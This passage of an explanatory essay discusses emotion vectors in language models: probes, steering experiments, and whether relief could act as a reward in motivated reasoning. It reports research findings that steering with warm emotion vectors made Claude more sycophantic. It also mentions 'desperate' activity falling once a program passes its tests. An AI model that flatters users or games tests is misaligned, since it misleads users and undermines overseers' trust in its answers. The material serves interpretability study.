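| Reward from relief | A fall in "desperate" activity once a program passes its tests | Evidence that the fall works as a reward |

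The vectors would be easy to misread in an experiment on motivated reasoning. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active than for a safe dose, although the user expressed no fear. The vector reflected the danger that the text described. A rise in "afraid" activity when a model reads damaging news about its favoured candidate could likewise reflect the content of the news, a problem that Westen's scans also had.

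Identity is harder to reproduce in a language model. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters, and they mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state by training another probe on dialogues in which characters hid or did not express what they felt. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue. But the ordinary texts that activated it most contained little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that these methods miss.

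The main difficulty with relief is timing. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, Westen called motivated judgments "doubly reinforcing" because partisans both suppress a bad feeling and gain a good one. Reinforcement strengthens a habit, but an ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so a drop in "desperate" activity cannot strengthen a habit beyond that conversation. It could do so only during training, if the biased answer also earned a reward.

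Steering would still allow a test that was not possible in the brain studies. Kaplan and colleagues found that people with more amygdala activity changed their minds less, but they could not alter that activity to test its effect. In the poll experiment, researchers could add an emotion vector before the seventh poll and measure whether the decoded lead or its influence on the estimate changes. It would be as sensible to add "loving" as "afraid", because adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while "afraid" and "desperate" had mixed effects. A model's agreement with a user may therefore have more to do with warmth than with threat.

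The researchers would need to try several steering strengths. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, report that the effects of steering do not simply grow with the strength of the emotion. Strengths are also hard to compare across models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine models tested, but similar strengths changed the measured emotion by 17 units in one model and 7,591 in another. Most of that gap came from differences in how the models' activations are spread out, so it does not mean that one model has far stronger emotions than the other.
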